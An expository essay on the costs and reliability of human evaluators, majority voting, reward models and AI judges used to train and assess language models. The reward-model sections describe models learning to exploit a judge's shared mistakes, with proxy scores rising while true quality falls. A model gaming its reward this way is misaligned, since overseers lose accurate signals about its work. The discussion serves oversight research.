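AI developers spend far more on computing than any published figure for human judgment. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to Financial Times figures reported by The Energy Mag (*OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*, 2026). It planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*). Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware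 estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). None of these totals lists payments to evaluators separately.

Mercor recruits contractors for OpenAI and other developers. They are often experts in subjects such as law, medicine and software engineering who rate AI answers, according to Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average. It also reports that Mercor has paid contractors more than $2 million a day, and that contractor pay makes up 60–70% of its gross revenue.

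At that rate, Mercor would pay contractors about $730 million a year, and its customers would spend between $1.0 and $1.2 billion. Their spending would equal 3–4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026, though Mercor has other customers. The comparison is very rough because some of the contractors' work probably isn't judging outputs, and developers also buy from Mercor's rivals. One rival, Scale AI, pays generalists in the United States about $20 an hour and some experts up to $150, according to a newsletter profile of the industry titled *Mercor*.

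Developers pay for expert time. The price of a judgment varies widely, mainly because a judgment can take anywhere from seconds to hours.

| Type of judgment | Cost of each | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label by GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | $54 |
| AI-written conversation with an AI preference label | $0.01–0.02 | $510–970 |
| Hate-speech label by a paid participant | $0.083 | $4,160 |
| Correct answer by one of Wen's readers | $3 | $150,000 |
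| GDPval comparison at an assumed $50–100 an hour | $91–182 | $4.5–9.1 million |

The hate-speech prices come from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), in which people labelled TikTok comments for about $12 an hour. At that wage, 8.3 cents pays for at most 25 seconds of work. The prices of AI-labelled conversations come from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). GDPval's 109-minute judgments cost 30 to 60 times as much as the $3 ones.

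The assumed hourly rates may be too low. At $85 an hour, a comparison that takes 109 minutes costs $154, and a developer who hires through a recruiter would also pay the recruiter's share. If contractors receive 60–70% of what developers pay, 50,000 comparisons would cost $11–13 million.

### Money, experts or delay

Even $13 million is only 0.04% of OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026. Anthropic could also afford it easily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A leading developer that collected only three-minute judgments for a set of this size would be doing so by choice, though a small company or university might not be able to afford longer ones.

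Cost matters more when a developer wants a judgment of every output it trains on. Judging ten million outputs at $91–182 each would cost $0.9 to $1.8 billion and take about 18 million hours, or 9,000 people working full time for a year. At that scale, developers would probably want an automatic substitute even if evaluators' ability never declined.

The supply of experts depends on the subject. The 50,000 comparisons would take about 91,000 hours. If Mercor's contractors earn $2 million a day at $85 an hour, they already work about 23,500 hours a day, so the whole group could finish in four days. But if only 20 people in the world understood the subject, each would need more than two years of full-time work. Higher pay could persuade them to do this instead of their research, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of experts.

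Delay can matter even when a developer has plenty of money and experts. Fifty thousand comparisons can happen at the same time, but rounds of training have to happen one after another. If a developer waited for a 109-minute judgment after each of 1,000 rounds, it would spend 76 days waiting.

A developer also has to consider how much more accurate human judgment is than a cheap automatic grader. If we assume that GDPval's experts made mistakes independently, they were right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%. A developer who already has the grader would pay $91–182 per comparison for expert judgment and get fewer than eight extra correct verdicts per hundred. Each extra correct verdict would therefore cost between $1,200 and $2,400. Many developers wouldn't pay that for training data, although a law firm might to avoid sending out a bad contract.

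This explains how developers could stop buying human judgments even if people judged as accurately as before. The value of a correct judgment is also hard to estimate, because random mistakes in training data do less harm than mistakes that judges share.

### Five quick raters instead of one slow one

A developer can keep the time limit short and take a majority vote. If five raters are each right 56% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 61% of the time. Reaching 85% would take about 75 such raters. At three minutes each, they would spend 225 minutes on an output like B, which one person could judge just as accurately in 30 minutes.

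Majority voting makes errors more likely when most raters would accept the same wrong output. Wen's evaluators accepted about 65% of the wrong answers from the model trained against the task-specific reward model. If five raters each independently had a 65% chance of accepting a wrong output, the majority would accept it 76% of the time.

Majority voting can raise or lower accuracy, even for raters with the same average accuracy. Suppose half of the outputs are wrong, and raters accept every output unless they find an error. If they have time to find errors in only 13% of the wrong outputs, each rater is right about 56% of the time. A majority of five would accept 98% of the wrong outputs and be right only 51% of the time.

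For these raters, a better rule would be to reject an output if any of them finds an error, which would raise accuracy to about 74%. But real raters also see errors that aren't there. If each one wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs, the group would reject 41% of them. Voting therefore works best when raters also say what is wrong with an output, so that someone can check those claims.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for AI verifiers. Pooling several of them greatly reduced the errors that got through, but it was expensive because each verifier had to check every answer. Random audits against the truth were cheap but removed far fewer errors. These results come from a controlled simulation, and human raters may make the same mistakes as one another more or less often than AI verifiers do.

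### Reward models and automated graders

The reward model in RLHF already replaces human judges in most rounds of training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that such a substitute should accept only true claims, require far fewer resources than producing the work, and remain reliable when another model is trained to win its approval. The paper argues that outside formal areas such as proofs, running programs and games, nothing meets the last requirement, not even human raters.

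Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models against a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the true quality of the outputs peaked and then fell.

Random mistakes do much less damage. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates an imperfect judge picking the best of N outputs. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times a perfect judge's. With ρ at 0.5 and 4,096 outputs, the judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain.

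Training against a judge is riskier because the model can learn to produce more of the outputs that the judge gets wrong. More ratings of the same kind would make the reward model better at predicting what raters think, including their shared mistakes. Better ratings could correct those mistakes but would take longer to collect. A developer could also retrain the reward model on new outputs after each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier, but where there are no known answers, this means paying people to rate the new outputs.

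Using AI models to produce the ratings avoids that cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while 5,000 human labels cost $416, about 77 times as much per label. According to *Mercor*, AI models can increasingly do simple labelling faster and more cheaply than suppliers such as Appen, an older labelling company. The saving is largest for judgments that take a person only seconds, which are also the least affected by the rising cost of checking.

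It's harder to know whether the cheap ratings are as good. *Human or Synthetic?* compared what a fixed budget buys in human and AI-made preference data, estimating the cost of the human data from an earlier project that had paid crowd workers at least $60,000. But another AI model judged the training results. If the labelling and judging models both prefer longer answers, for example, longer answers would score as an improvement.

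Catalini calls using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" and warns that systems with the same assumptions can confirm each other's errors. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to people. In the climate study, all three raters missed the same five planted problems. A group of people and models might share fewer mistakes than a group of either alone, as long as the people give their verdicts before seeing the models' answers.

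### When an AI judge saves human labels

Even a poor AI judge could be useful if people measured its error rate and corrected for it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* works out when this is cheaper than having people check a random sample of a model's answers. The method estimates how often a model is right overall, not whether any one answer is right.

Suppose the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If it accepts a share q of all the model's answers, the model's true accuracy θ (theta) is

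θ = (q − f)/(s − f)

On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If a judge with these rates accepted 62.3% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy would be 50%. But if people had measured the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers as 35.2% instead of 40.2%, they would estimate the model's accuracy at 55%.

People therefore have to check enough answers to measure s and f precisely, which can take more work than checking the model directly. In this example, it would take about 3.7 times as many human labels, even if the AI judge were free.

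In the study, eight models judged one another, giving 56 pairs on each of two sets of questions. The judge reduced the number of human labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much weaker model. That result isn't much help to a developer whose newest model is stronger than any available judge.

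For the six successful pairs, the researchers also calculated the price per human label above which the AI judge saves money: about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. In all six cases, people would be cheaper at 8.3 cents per label and the judge would be cheaper at GDPval's $91 or more. In the other 50 pairs, the judge wouldn't save money at any label price.

These calculations leave out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure f, which favours the AI judge. They also cover only multiple-choice questions with known answers. Open-ended work might give the judge more ways to be wrong, and the people checking it would make mistakes too.

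Measuring a model's overall accuracy doesn't take many human labels. With 200 labels spread proportionally across GPT-5.5's answers at different confidence levels, the estimate of its accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. At $91–182 each, 200 judgments would cost $18,000–36,000. Developers can afford slow, careful judgments to measure how good a model is, even if they can't afford them for every output used in training.

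AI judges can also save experts' time without replacing their verdicts. Nie and colleagues built a filter that removes invalid solutions before experts see them. One part proposes errors in a solution, and another checks whether each error is real. They designed the filter to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing very few valid ones. It worked well on three sets of maths problems, and experts confirmed findings from its use on mathematical papers and open conjectures.

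Suppose 10 of 100 candidate solutions are valid, and a filter rejects 70% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. Experts would then read about 37 solutions instead of 100, and would lose an average of one valid solution per 200 candidates. But the filter would have missed the errors in the 27 remaining invalid solutions. If people also find those errors harder to spot, each solution would take longer to read, and the experts would save less than 63% of their reading time.
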